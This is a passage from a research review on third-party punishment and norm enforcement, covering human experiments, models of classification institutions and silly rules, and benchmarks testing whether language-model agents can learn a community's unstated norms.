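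Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, found that people who help without first checking the personal cost tend to be trustworthy. They found no such pattern for people who punish without checking it. An enforcer that punishes automatically, whatever the cost to itself, therefore can't count on people to admire its commitment.

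### Paying people to punish

If observers judge punishers by their motives, paying punishers should change how observers judge them. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested this in ten experiments with American participants. In their game, a dictator received 20 dollars and either kept it all or split it equally with a receiver. A punisher could then take 5 or 10 dollars from the dictator, whatever the dictator had done. Some punishers received a bonus each time they punished. The dictators knew about the bonus but not its size.

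In the first experiment, 950 dictators played once. The researchers later calculated receivers' average earnings, which imply that about 58% of dictators shared with no punisher present, 59% with an unpaid punisher and 49% with a paid one. The size of the fine, 5 or 10 dollars, made no detectable difference.

The second experiment had 668 participants play 12 rounds, with a new partner each time. For four rounds there were no punishers, and sharing declined. Dictators then played four rounds with punishers who were paid a 5-cent bonus and four with unpaid ones, in either order. Sharing held steady with unpaid punishers and fell sharply with paid ones. The fall came in the first round with paid punishers, before any of them had acted.

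| | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Punished a dictator who kept everything | 51% | 72% |
| Punished a dictator who split equally | 8% | 23% |
| What a dictator gave up on average by sharing, with a 10-dollar fine | $5.70 | $5.10 |

The last row assumes that punishment rates were the same for both sizes of fine. It shows why Alam and Rai doubt that dictators were responding to the punishment itself. Payment increased punishment of fair dictators, but it increased punishment of selfish ones at least as much, so sharing became slightly cheaper relative to keeping the money. Dictators who cared only about their average earnings had no reason to share less.

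A cautious dictator might have had a reason to keep the 20 dollars. Doing so guaranteed at least 10 dollars, even after the larger fine. A dictator who shared would end up with nothing if the punisher took away 10 dollars, and a punisher who earned a bonus seemed more likely to do that.

The third experiment partly answers this objection. Alam and Rai told 994 dictators that they were playing with a human punisher, but a program always fined those who kept the money and never fined those who shared, so every dictator ended each round with 10 dollars. Over eight rounds without an unfair fine, sharing rose by about the same amount in both groups, and dictators who believed that their punisher was paid never caught up. They may still have expected an unfair fine, however.

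In the fourth experiment, with 1,011 dictators, some learned that the punisher could fine only those who kept everything. Among them, payment no longer reduced sharing. Alam and Rai note that this rule both protected fair dictators and made clear to everyone that the fine was meant to discourage selfishness. They can't say how much each contributed. In the pooled data from all four experiments, which covered 12,395 decisions, dictators were clearly less likely to share with a paid punisher. In a further experiment, they found the same basic effect in a public goods game.

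Receivers, who had the most to gain from sharing, did not foresee any of this. Alam and Rai let 399 of them choose their punisher and told them to aim for the highest earnings. About 43% chose a paid punisher, 33% chose no punisher and the rest chose an unpaid one. Most of those who chose a paid punisher also chose the larger fine. That group, about a quarter of all receivers, could expect $4.73, almost 20% less than the $5.84 they would have expected with no punisher. The average loss from choosing a paid punisher was nearer 17%.

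The remaining experiments asked people what they expected. Of 286 people who read a description of the game, 85% thought that a punisher would make dictators share more, and 63% thought that receivers would earn more if the punisher was paid. Among 398 people who imagined playing with a paid punisher, 78% of those in the receiver's role believed that dictators cared more about money than about fair treatment, but only 49% of those in the dictator's role did. Payment also seems to have changed what people thought the norm was, since 72% of people who imagined a paid punisher said that the game was about earning as much as possible, compared with 53% of those who imagined an unpaid one.

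Alam and Rai suggest that groups may keep punishing because they believe it works, whether or not it does. They also see a parallel with police forces that reward officers for meeting ticket or arrest quotas. Such quotas are very different from a 5-cent bonus in an online game, and people who live under a police force for years may learn things about it that players in the dictator role can't learn in eight rounds.

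The experiments also don't compare paid punishment with costly punishment. Alam and Rai mention no charge for punishing in either condition, so punishing apparently cost their unpaid punishers nothing, whereas the observers in Zurich had to pay. The unpaid punishers still kept sharing steady in the repeated game, so in this setting punishers didn't need to pay to be effective, though it did matter that they had nothing to gain.

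### What an AI agent's punishment could signal

The signal a human bystander sends by punishing depends on what they give up to do it, why they do it, and whether the offender might retaliate. An AI agent differs on all three points.

An agent may punish by posting a bad review or reporting a seller to a marketplace. This takes a fraction of a second and uses almost none of its principal's resources, and an agent that works for a dishonest firm can do it just as easily. In the worked example above, if punishing were easy for all 200 Signallers, they would all punish. Half of the punishers would then be exploitative, and a Chooser who accepted them would lose 5 on average, the same as if there were no signal.

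Some punishments by agents do have a cost, but the principal bears it, as the retailer does if its purchasing agent drops the manufacturer. Other firms may reasonably conclude that the retailer takes court rulings seriously, if they believe it chose this policy. They learn little about the agent, which would have dropped any supplier it was instructed to drop.

The motive also belongs to the principal, or to the company that operates the agent. A marketplace might keep the fines its agent imposes, or a firm's agent might report mostly competitors' violations. Sellers can't see inside such an arrangement, so they may suspect that the agent would fine them even if they followed the rules. On Alam and Rai's account, they would then have less reason to comply. An operator could copy the fourth experiment and limit the agent to punishing listed violations, but this helps only if sellers believe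 the limit holds. Alam and Rai point out that somebody has to hold the authorities to such limits, which creates another cooperation problem.

An agent that punishes without any gain to its operator might have an advantage over a human punisher. Alam and Rai expect that punishment also loses its effect when people suspect the punisher of racial bias or of enjoying cruelty. People might be less likely to suspect software of these motives, although software can certainly be biased.

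An AI agent also can't fear a beating or lose a friend. *Both Loved and Feared* concludes that people see third-party punishers as both formidable and likeable, but that perhaps only dominant individuals, who can punish at less risk, can gain from this. An agent punishes at less risk than even the most dominant person, so it can't impress anyone with its courage. Any retaliation will fall on its principal, if the target can identify who that is.

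These arguments concern only what people can infer about the punisher. A fine from an agent reduces a seller's income as much as a fine from a person, but the seller may not take it as disapproval. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) distinguishes between a machine's response to what someone does and whether that person interprets the response as an expression of social obligation. Sellers who see a fine as a cost of doing business will weigh it against the profit from cheating, and may go back to cheating when the agent isn't monitoring them.

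The findings on paid human punishers have not been tested with AI agents. Alam and Rai told their participants that all the punishers were human, and the experiments on machine punishers described below do not vary whether anyone profits from the punishment.

### How people respond to machine punishers

The closest experiment to date, published in 2025, let people choose who would punish them. Four members of each group could contribute up to 200 points to a common project, and anyone who contributed less had to accept a penalty. They could choose whether a computer or a fifth participant, who never contributed, would impose it. In one version, both had to follow the same table of penalties. Another version had two tables, so someone who contributed 100 points would lose either 95 or 150. The computer picked a table at random, while the human chose one. In a third version, contributors did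 not know how large the penalty would be.

People who had broken the rule preferred the computer when the penalty was uncertain and their violation was large, perhaps because they expected an angry human to be harsher. They mostly rated penalties from the two sources as equally fair, but a mild penalty seemed fairer when a human had chosen it. This fits the signalling account, since a person who could have been harsher shows goodwill by being lenient, which a random draw cannot do.

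Other studies asked people to judge penalties given to others. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi, in *Perceptions of Justice*, described the same penalty as the decision of either an AI or a human judge. Respondents thought the AI's penalty would deter more, but the difference was clear only when the offence was failing to pick up after a dog, not when it was lighting a fire in a dry area. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, had 7,651 participants assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human's, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final word, even if the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. A token human reviewer may thus be enough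 to make many people accept a machine's penalty, which is concerning if the reviewer doesn't check anything.

People don't seem less willing to follow a rule merely because a machine set it. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans a pile of 20 coins, worth 10 cents each, that shrank by one coin every second. Participants could stop the clock at any time and keep what was left. The rule was to wait for a sign to change, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Of those who believed that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% of those who believed that another participant had. The experiment had no punishment, so it didn't test whether people would accept a fine from ChatGPT for breaking the rule.

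Findings on cooperation with machines are more mixed. People often cooperate less with partners they take to be machines, which researchers call the machine penalty. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues ran a public goods game with nearly 2,000 people. Letting group members either reward or punish each other raised cooperation with supposed machines, but only the two together closed the gap with supposed humans. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when players received only anonymous, group-level feedback, the group's behaviour predicted how much they cooperated, but the label on their partners did not.

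How an agent behaves also affects how much people cooperate with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a partner before each of ten rounds and knew whether the partner was human or an AI agent. They cooperated with agents that acted fairly about as much as with humans, but less with agents that were selfish or that always cooperated.

None of these designs tests whether people trust an agent, or its principal, more after seeing the agent punish a stranger's wrongdoing. Alam and Rai's game could test this with only small changes. Dictators could learn that an AI agent decides on the fines, and that the money goes to the agent's operator in one condition and to nobody in the other.

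## How a group comes to punish the same acts

If only the retailer stops ordering, the manufacturer loses one account and may still gain by ignoring the court. A boycott deters it only if enough customers join, which requires them to agree on what the manufacturer did wrong and to expect each other to act on it. Turkana age-mates establish both by talking before they beat anyone, but a manufacturer's customers may never have met.

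Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, modelled how strangers who don't care about one another could punish together without a government that punishes or an inborn taste for fairness. They argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) that assuming a government skips the problem of how people build a legal order without one, and that assuming a taste for fairness skips the question of how people acquired it.

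### Two buyers and a seller

In the model, two buyers order from the same seller every period, say a month, and pay in advance. Occasionally the seller can save money on one buyer's order, for example by switching to a cheaper delivery service. Nobody can force him to make up for a bad delivery, and cheating one buyer does not harm the other.

Suppose a seller has two buyers, and each pays $100 a month for goods that are worth $150 to her and cost him $60 to supply. He earns $40 a month from each buyer and saves $60 by cheating one of them. Everyone values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. If only the cheated buyer stays away the next month, the seller loses $36 in today's money and still gains by cheating. If both stay away, he loses $72 and would have done better to be honest. Deterrence therefore depends on the second buyer, who is a third-party punisher by the test of harm because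 she has to give up a month's goods over a wrong done to someone else.

She also has to know that a wrong has occurred, and buyers may judge the same delivery differently. A buyer who keeps almost no stock has to stop work when parts arrive two days late, while one with a full warehouse barely notices. Hadfield and Weingast assume that neither the seller nor the other buyer can predict what a given buyer will count as cheating. If the buyers agreed to boycott whenever either of them felt cheated, the seller would not know which acts to avoid. Earlier models of reputation and boycotts mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming that everyone recognises cheating when they see it.

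Hadfield and Weingast therefore add a classification institution. When a buyer complains, it announces whether the seller's act was wrongful, but it has no power to punish anyone. Its past decisions and general rules let all three parties predict how it would judge a new case. Both buyers boycott the seller for one month after any act that the institution classes as wrongful, whichever of them the act harmed. The institution only has to give everyone the same answer, and it need not share either buyer's view of what cheating is.

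### Why a buyer would join in

Suppose the seller gets a chance to cheat each buyer in one month out of five. If nothing deters him, he takes every chance, and a buyer earns an average of 0.8 × $150 − $100 = $20 a month, which is still enough to keep her ordering. If he never cheated, she would earn $50 a month. A one-month boycott therefore costs her about $20 and could earn her up to $30 more in every later month.

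The gain depends on how often the institution agrees with her. If *r* is the share of the acts she regards as cheating that it also classes as wrongful, a boycott that secures deterrence from then on is worth joining when

*r* × *θ* × *V* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ (1 − *θ*) × *V* − *P*.

*V* is what the goods are worth to her, *P* is the price, *θ* is the monthly chance that the seller could cheat her, and *δ* is the present value of a dollar next month. The left side is what she would lose to all the future cheating that the boycott prevents, and the right side is the month's profit she gives up by boycotting. With the figures above, *r* only has to exceed 0.07, so she would have reason to boycott even if the institution sided with her only one time in ten. People can have reason to enforce a set of rules they mostly disagree with, provided that having no rules would be worse.

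This calculation assumes that her boycott causes the deterrence. After a violation, she might prefer to keep ordering and hope that the seller still fears a boycott next time. Hadfield and Weingast answer that the seller and the other buyer can't see whether she still thinks the institution serves her interests, only whether she boycotts. If she doesn't, they conclude that she has given up on it. The other buyer then has no reason to boycott alone, and the seller cheats both of them whenever he can. By boycotting, she signals that she still supports the institution and so keeps her own protection. In the experiments on reputation, people learn from the punishment whether the punisher would make a good partner, while here they learn whether the system of enforcement still holds.

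The signal works only if there is some doubt about her support, since otherwise the others would learn nothing from a missed boycott. But with too much doubt, the threat of a boycott no longer deters cheating. In the example, each buyer who stays away costs the seller $36, so he expects to profit from cheating if he thinks each buyer is less than about 83% likely to join the boycott.

Hadfield and Weingast argue that the classifications must be general, stable, clear, consistent, public and directed at future conduct to keep enough people willing to punish. They argue that the classifications must also come from neutral, impersonal reasoning that is open to argument from the people concerned.

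The proof shows that such an arrangement can last, but not how one would begin. It also assumes that a boycott needs both buyers, which gives each of them a reason to join. Among a thousand customers, one who quietly kept ordering would change nothing and might not be noticed, so the second-order free rider problem would return. The quorum model of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles has the same limit, because a punisher gains only when her participation is decisive. The institution also doesn't have to protect everyone. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if a boycott by two wealthy buyers is enough to deter the seller, the rules can ignore a third buyer who is a peasant.

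### From gossip to councils and courts

A group can share a classification of which acts are wrong without anyone being in charge of it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, small foraging bands probably classified acts through group discussion, and the classifying merged with the punishing, because mocking a man for boasting also shows everyone present that boasting is wrong. People can learn what such a group forbids only by watching what its members avoid and punish, or by asking them. Newcomers have to learn how to punish as well as what to punish. Researchers call the rules for how to punish metanorms, and according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, these rules vary so much across societies that people must be able to learn them.

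Gossip takes little effort and needs no officials, and it works well while everyone hears the same talk and leads similar lives. As a group grows, its members take up different trades, come from different places and face cases nobody has discussed before. A village of farmers will agree about a straying pig, but a town of farmers, hauliers and moneylenders may not agree on whether a debtor can repay late after a bad harvest. If half the town shuns him while the other half trades with him, he has little reason to pay, and the people who shun him may even look like the offenders.

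Gillian Hadfield calls the result a demand for law, meaning a demand for an identifiable body that can fill gaps and settle disagreements. The body has to give a single answer, and everyone has to know that everyone else has heard it, but the answer need not be wiser than the gossip. Hadfield and Weingast's examples include village elders who state the customs, merchant guilds, rabbinical teachings and the United States Supreme Court. They suggest that established legal systems usually have one highest court because two courts of equal rank could give contradictory answers.

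An identifiable body can also deliberately change which acts count as violations. A legislature can require seatbelts from a certain date, and most people will adjust. Where the classification of acts is only implicit, a norm changes only as people gradually notice that others have stopped enforcing it, and in the meantime nobody is sure what to punish. People subject to several bodies need some way to settle which one applies. In the United States, the Constitution lets a religious congregation shun members for dressing immodestly but doesn't let it beat children.

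The Enga courts combine the two methods. The magistrates announce the compensation in front of a crowd that jeers, testifies and contributes money, so villagers learn both the ruling and what their neighbours think of it.

### Silly rules as a test of whether people still punish

People who know what is punishable still need to know whether others will punish it. Serious violations are rare where enforcement works, so people learn little about this from them. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, suggest that people learn it partly from silly rules, which are enforced norms whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. If a guest comes to a funeral in beach clothes and nobody objects, the mourners suffer no material loss but get some evidence that the others may not enforce more important norms.

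One example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with shotguns. One man makes arrows 2.3 metres long, far longer than anyone else's, and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. The rules don't seem silly to the Awá, who associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and cooking with masculinity and divinity.

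Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with simulated groups of 100 agents. Some agents, the punishers, always punished violations, and the rest never did. In each interaction, an outsider could break a rule against one agent, the victim, while another agent watched. The outsider followed the rule only if the bystander was a punisher. If the rule was important, the victim gained 1 point when the outsider followed it and lost 1 when the outsider broke it. If the rule was silly, the victim's score didn't change either way. Punishers lost a small part of their score in every interaction for signaling that they were punishers. Anyone could leave the group for good and score 0 from then on, so staying was worthwhile only if more than half of the members were punishers. The simulations added silly interactions without reducing the number of important ones.

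When 60% of members were punishers and everyone was fairly sure of this, silly rules did only harm. An average member, who was the victim half the time, gained 0.1 points from each important interaction. There were nine silly interactions for each important one, and a punisher lost 0.02 points to signalling in each of the ten, or 0.2 points in total. These groups collapsed quickly.

The researchers then kept the share of punishers at 60% but made members less sure of it, as if they had watched only two bystanders instead of 50. A single bystander who fails to punish then lowers a member's estimate from 60% to 40%, rather than to 59%. Members who leave after seeing a few such failures never return, even though most bystanders do punish. With a low signalling cost and nine silly interactions for each important one, about 75% of 1,000 groups survived 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members.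 Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and those that did survive lost most of their members before stabilising. Silly rules helped because members could watch many bystanders before risking much.

In a third set of simulations, the share of punishers had actually fallen to 40%, so members were better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules dissolved sooner, which in this case was better for them.

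The benefit of silly rules depends on the assumption that a person who punishes one kind of violation punishes every kind. If so, someone who sees a neighbour scold a badly dressed guest learns that the neighbour would also shun a cheat. But real people may care a lot about dress and little about unpaid bills, and in such a group silly rules would give members false confidence that cheats will be punished. The simulations can't show how often people who enforce dress rules also punish cheats.

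### Silly rules as practice

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a second simulation, in which silly rules had a different function. Its computer agents were trained by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and repeating those that earned points. They began with no notion of a rule or a punishment. Eight at a time moved around a simple map and earned 4 points for each berry they ate. One kind of berry was poisonous, and 100 time steps after an agent ate it, every further berry was worth only 1 point. The delay made it hard to learn which kind of berry was poisonous.

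In some runs the poisonous berry was taboo. When an agent ate one, the others saw that agent change colour, but the agent couldn't see the change itself. Any agent could zap another, in which case the zapper lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target had changed colour, the zapper gained 15 points instead. In a third condition, eating a harmless berry was also taboo and had the same consequences.

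Agents did better with the taboo on the poisonous berry than without it, even after the losses from punishment, because being zapped immediately taught them to avoid the berry, which the delayed poison could not do. They did better still with the second, pointless taboo. Köster and colleagues' explanation is that agents have to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately, but once they learn to zap marked agents, they can do so whichever berry was eaten. The pointless taboo produced more violations to practise on, so agents learned to enforce sooner, and compliance with both taboos followed. *Silly Rules Improve the Capacity of Agents to Learn Stable Enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports the better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. This would be expected if the pointless taboo mainly speeds up training, since agents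 that have already learned to enforce gain little from more practice and still lose points to the taboo.

The experiment doesn't examine how offenders are classified, because the colour change marks every one correctly. It also doesn't address why people punish when it leaves them worse off, because its punishers gain more than they lose. Köster and colleagues compare the experiment to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could declare acts unlawful and juries declared offenders outlaws, but ordinary people enforced these rulings. They had a duty to shun outlaws and could take their property or even kill them without consequences.

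Silly rules have other possible explanations. They may be easy ways to mark group membership, or by-products of copying. People who depend on maize often soak it in an alkaline solution, which prevents illness, without knowing why it helps, and a group that passes on useful customs it doesn't understand will pass on useless ones too. Köster and colleagues doubt that these accounts can explain why silly rules are so common. But Boyd and Richerson found that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, so a pointless rule can survive without benefiting anyone. The simulations show that silly rules could help a group, but they don't show that real groups with more of them last longer.

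*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on silly rules and found that language models joining a group mostly failed to learn them, even with a record of members following them, unless the models had an added component for inferring norms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already asked what would happen if many AI agents, such as self-driving cars, joined human groups and ignored the silly rules. People would have fewer chances to see whether others still punish, much as if the group had dropped some of those rules. Machines that enforced silly rules could also keep people from learning this. If software turned away every badly dressed guest, nobody would learn whether the other guests would have objected. The researchers left both questions open.

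### Institutions that AI agents could consult

An agent that buys for the retailer can't learn a supplier's reputation from casual conversation in the trade. In their 2026 Knight paper, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose digital counterparts of human classification institutions, which agents could consult when they have to make a decision.

| Institution | What it does today | What it could do for AI agents |
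|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Confirms a website's identity and can withdraw the certificate after a security breach | Certify who an agent is and that it meets stated standards of behaviour |
| Reputation network | Collects ratings of sellers and gig workers | Link an agent's record to its identity, so that others can refuse to deal with it |
| Hash registry | Stores digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, which platforms use to block them | List other material that a community has rejected or approved, such as lessons for AI tutors |
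| Model specification institution | Does not exist yet | Write standards for agents and answer questions about particular cases |

The first three exist, but not yet for this purpose. Today's certificate authorities can't check how an agent behaves. A certificate for good behaviour would also need a way to confirm that the agent now running is the one that passed the test, and agents that meet in a marketplace would need a way to check each other's certificates. Reputation networks already punish by exclusion, but a low rating classifies behaviour poorly, because an agent that sees only the number can't tell whether the seller cheats, delivers slowly or once annoyed a customer.

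The new idea is the model specification institution, in which citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries would write and update a document of standards. They would also produce examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct for training agents, and run a service that agents could query while working. Hadfield and her co-authors want democratic procedures, not the companies that build the agents, to decide who sits on these bodies, as the law does for juries.

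Suppose an elected official messages the retailer, urging it to stop buying from a supplier who opposed his re-election. The retailer has told its agent to choose suppliers on price, quality and reliability, but hasn't told it whether to obey officials. A trade association could run an institution with a written rule that members' agents must resist political pressure when choosing suppliers. That rule would probably be enough for the agent to keep the supplier.

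If the official instead alleges unfair labour practices, the document may not be enough, because the facts may be unproven and the labour rules themselves may be in dispute. The agent could then send the question to a human jury, or to a program that predicts such a jury's verdict and that the institution regularly checks against real verdicts. A government could run a similar service to confirm whether a court order is valid, which would settle the case of the manufacturer that ignored one.

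Agents would learn from these institutions what to punish, but the institutions alone would not give agents or their principals a reason to do it. Hadfield and her co-authors argue separately that agents must take part in punishing. In the 2012 model, a buyer has a reason to punish because she expects to need protection herself. The retailer may well expect to need protection too, but its agent would act on that reason only if the retailer told it to or the agent's developers had trained it to.

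The proposal also fits poorly with the model, which requires a single answer on whether conduct is wrongful. Retailers could choose whether to join their association's institution, and other trades and governments could run their own. If the hauliers' institution classed the manufacturer's conduct as wrongful and the retailers' did not, some agents would boycott the manufacturer while others kept buying, and it might lose too little business to change what it does.

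## Whether AI agents can learn what a community punishes

An AI agent can look up a trade association's written rules, but most groups never write down much of what they punish. A new employee at a care home learns who may change the television channel by watching who gets told off for it. An agent that can't learn this way will keep breaking unwritten rules, and it won't know when others deserve punishment.

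### Competence and compliance

The researchers who proposed model specification institutions also define normative competence formally. They describe a community, *θ*, by how it classifies acts as permissible or not (*C*), how its members respond to violations (*σ*), and the settled pattern of behaviour that results (*π*), from which nobody gains by departing alone. A newcomer does not know *θ*. Let *K*(*θ*) be what an agent that did know it would earn there, after subtracting expected sanctions, and let *V*(*θ*) be what the newcomer earns. The newcomer is competent within a margin *ε* if

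average over *θ* of [*K*(*θ*) − *V*(*θ*)] ≤ *ε*.

The average covers every community the agent might enter, weighted by how likely the agent is to enter it. An agent that knows one village's customs thoroughly but does badly everywhere else therefore isn't competent.

Their other measure, sanction regret, counts how many more punishable acts an agent commits than a member who keeps to the settled pattern:

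*SR* = sum over *t* of *δ*ᵗ × (*x*ₜ − *m*ₜ).

*x*ₜ is 1 if the agent commits a punishable act at step *t* and 0 if it doesn't, *m*ₜ is defined the same way for the member, and *δ* gives later acts less weight. An act counts whether or not anyone notices it.

Suppose that breaking a rule saves an agent $5 each time, and that the community catches one violation in 20 and fines the violator $100. The expected fine per violation is also $5, so an agent that breaks the rule 100 times earns as much on average as one that never does. The two are equally competent, but the first has a regret of about 100 and the second has none. If software could hide its violations better than people can, the agent that broke the rule most would earn the most.

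The reverse can also happen. A purchasing agent that places no orders has zero regret, because it never buys from a supplier who defies the courts, but it is useless to the retailer.

If an agent can discover a rule only by breaking it and being punished, even the best possible newcomer does worse than one that knew the rule from the start. So the size of this gap depends partly on how much a newcomer can learn by watching.

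### A newcomer in a community with odd rules

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by placing language models in small simulated communities with an unstated norm. Six to ten agents move around a grid that represents a café, each with a task such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One agent, the newcomer, is a language model, and simple planning programs control the rest. The 50 norms are all silly rules, so a model can't rely on customs it learned in training. Some restrict access, for example by forbidding everyone to leave through the bottom door. Others prescribe a procedure, such as pausing after every two moves, queuing in a zigzag, or seating people in orange shirts in particular seats.

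Any agent can break the norm, but it then loses 20 points, as many as it earns for completing both parts of its task, and is marked with a red X for one step. At least one neighbour ignores the norm, so the newcomer can learn from others' violations as well as its own.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it chooses a move and writes down its current guess about the norm. Li and colleagues then freeze the last guess and test the model in three new episodes in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. Joint success means completing the task without any violations. In every test the shortest route breaks the norm, so a planner that ignores norms completes every task but never achieves joint success.

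| Joint success, % | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best person on each of 25 norms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

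The models mainly struggle to work out what the norm is. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its rate of joint success in the café (completing the task without breaking the norm) more than doubled. Opus 5 scored 95.7% on task completion alone, so it failed mostly by breaking norms along the way. The two best models lost little of what they had learned when they moved to a new place. Four smaller open models never scored above 4%.

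The human figure in the table is the best result for each norm among about four people, since fifty people recruited online each attempted two of the 25 norms. Li and colleagues only wanted to show that people can solve the puzzles, and the figure does show that, but a typical person may have done much worse. The models would also have looked better if the table gave their best of four attempts. Each model had only one attempt at learning each norm, so the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be partly due to luck.

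Li and colleagues also trained simple reinforcement-learning programs from scratch for a million steps on each norm. The best reached 12.7%. One version completed every task in the café when violations and collisions weren't penalized, but scored only 10.7% on task completion when they were. It spent over half its steps waiting, and in about a fifth of its tests it only waited, like the purchasing agent that never places an order.

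### Learning from one's own punishment but not from other people's

Li and colleagues had a language model rate how close each written guess was to the true norm, and compared the ratings before and after different events. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw somebody else punished, and hardly at all after it watched others comply. For the stronger models, the guesses got better for about 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the newcomers kept breaking the norm and losing points for it.

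In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six cells of anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Over the next 56 steps, its neighbours made 173 such moves and none got a red X. Every violation in NormGym gets a red X, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the guess. The model dropped the guess only when it lost points itself.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that much of the value of punishment among people comes from its effect on those who watch. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats a sanction mainly as information for everyone who sees or hears of it, and argues that people even have to learn which reactions count as disapproval. At an Enga hearing, a crowd can learn from the punishment of one offender.

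Agents that learn only from their own penalties would require more punishment than people do. If a hundred such agents joined a community separately, each would have to violate a norm at least once to learn it, and somebody would have to punish each of them. A hundred people might need only a few examples between them, because they can learn from seeing others punished. The agents would therefore increase the burden on punishers, and evolutionary models already don't easily explain why anyone accepts that burden. A newcomer that learns nothing from seeing others comply would also do worst in the most orderly communities, where it would see few violations except its own.

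A community's compliance can reveal its norms. If someone in a hurry walks around a lawn when nobody is stopping her from crossing it, that is some evidence of a rule against walking on the grass. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) builds simulated agents that assume the people around them share a set of norms and infer which norms best explain everyone's behaviour. An agent that joins an existing group can learn its norms this way. The paper leaves open why agents would comply, and it suggests that language models could supply the initial guesses about which norms are likely.

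Some of the asymmetry in NormGym may come from how evidence reaches the models. A neighbour's violation appears as a mark in the picture for one step. When the newcomer itself breaks the norm, the violation is reported in the accompanying text and in the model's record of its last ten steps. A model that reads text better than pictures would then learn more from its own mistakes even if it had no trouble learning from others. When Li and colleagues asked their human participants what they had relied on, most named either watching others or both watching others and their own violations. But people's accounts of how they solved a puzzle are not very reliable.

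Training didn't remove the asymmetry. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most successful version was trained both to choose permissible moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Its joint success rose from 0% to 13.7%, but its guesses still barely changed after it saw others comply or get punished. A larger model might have gained more from the same training.

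Software has one advantage over people here. An operator can copy one agent's written guess about what a community punishes to all its other agents, so a hundred agents from one company might need only one violation between them to learn from. Agents from different companies would need something like the registries and reputation networks described earlier to share it.

### Habits mistaken for rules

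An agent that watches others more closely could make the opposite mistake and infer norms that don't exist, because people do many things that no norm requires. Wynn and colleagues tested for this in a debate where a small model, Gemma-3 4B, joins two other language models to answer hard exam questions. Gemma does better when it can read the others' reasoning, but they share it only with members who follow the group's norm, which may be to write more than 400 words or to replace "because" with the invented word "brimble". If Gemma breaks the norm, they reply "No response." without explaining why. In some rounds, Gemma only watches.

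A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when the much more capable Claude Sonnet generated its messages. Its accuracy stayed below 30%, far lower than when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally.

Wynn and colleagues then added a step they call a normative module, in which a model rewrites the newcomer's draft to fit the community. They tried four designs. The simplest imitates the style of accepted messages, another writes down a rule and then applies it, a third compares accepted messages with refused ones, and the last keeps notes on what each member seems to expect. All four helped considerably, but the results depended heavily on the kind of norm and on which model did the rewriting.

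Next, the other members acquired personal habits that nobody enforced, such as writing only in lower case. The modules that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the module inferred that every response needed that symbol, a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Modules that looked at refusals still copied habits, but somewhat less.

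Children also copy pointless actions, partly because they take them for norms, but they do it less when copying has a downside. To test whether models would also copy less, Wynn and colleagues capped the newcomer's responses at 200 words and gave the others habits that used up many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Models went on copying, and accuracy and norm-following fell steeply in nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used for rewriting, both fell by more than half. The test overstates the problem for any norm that conflicts with the cap, such as a 400-word minimum, but a newcomer that uses up its words on a sonnet has clearly misjudged what the group requires.

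### Why the two tests disagree about copying

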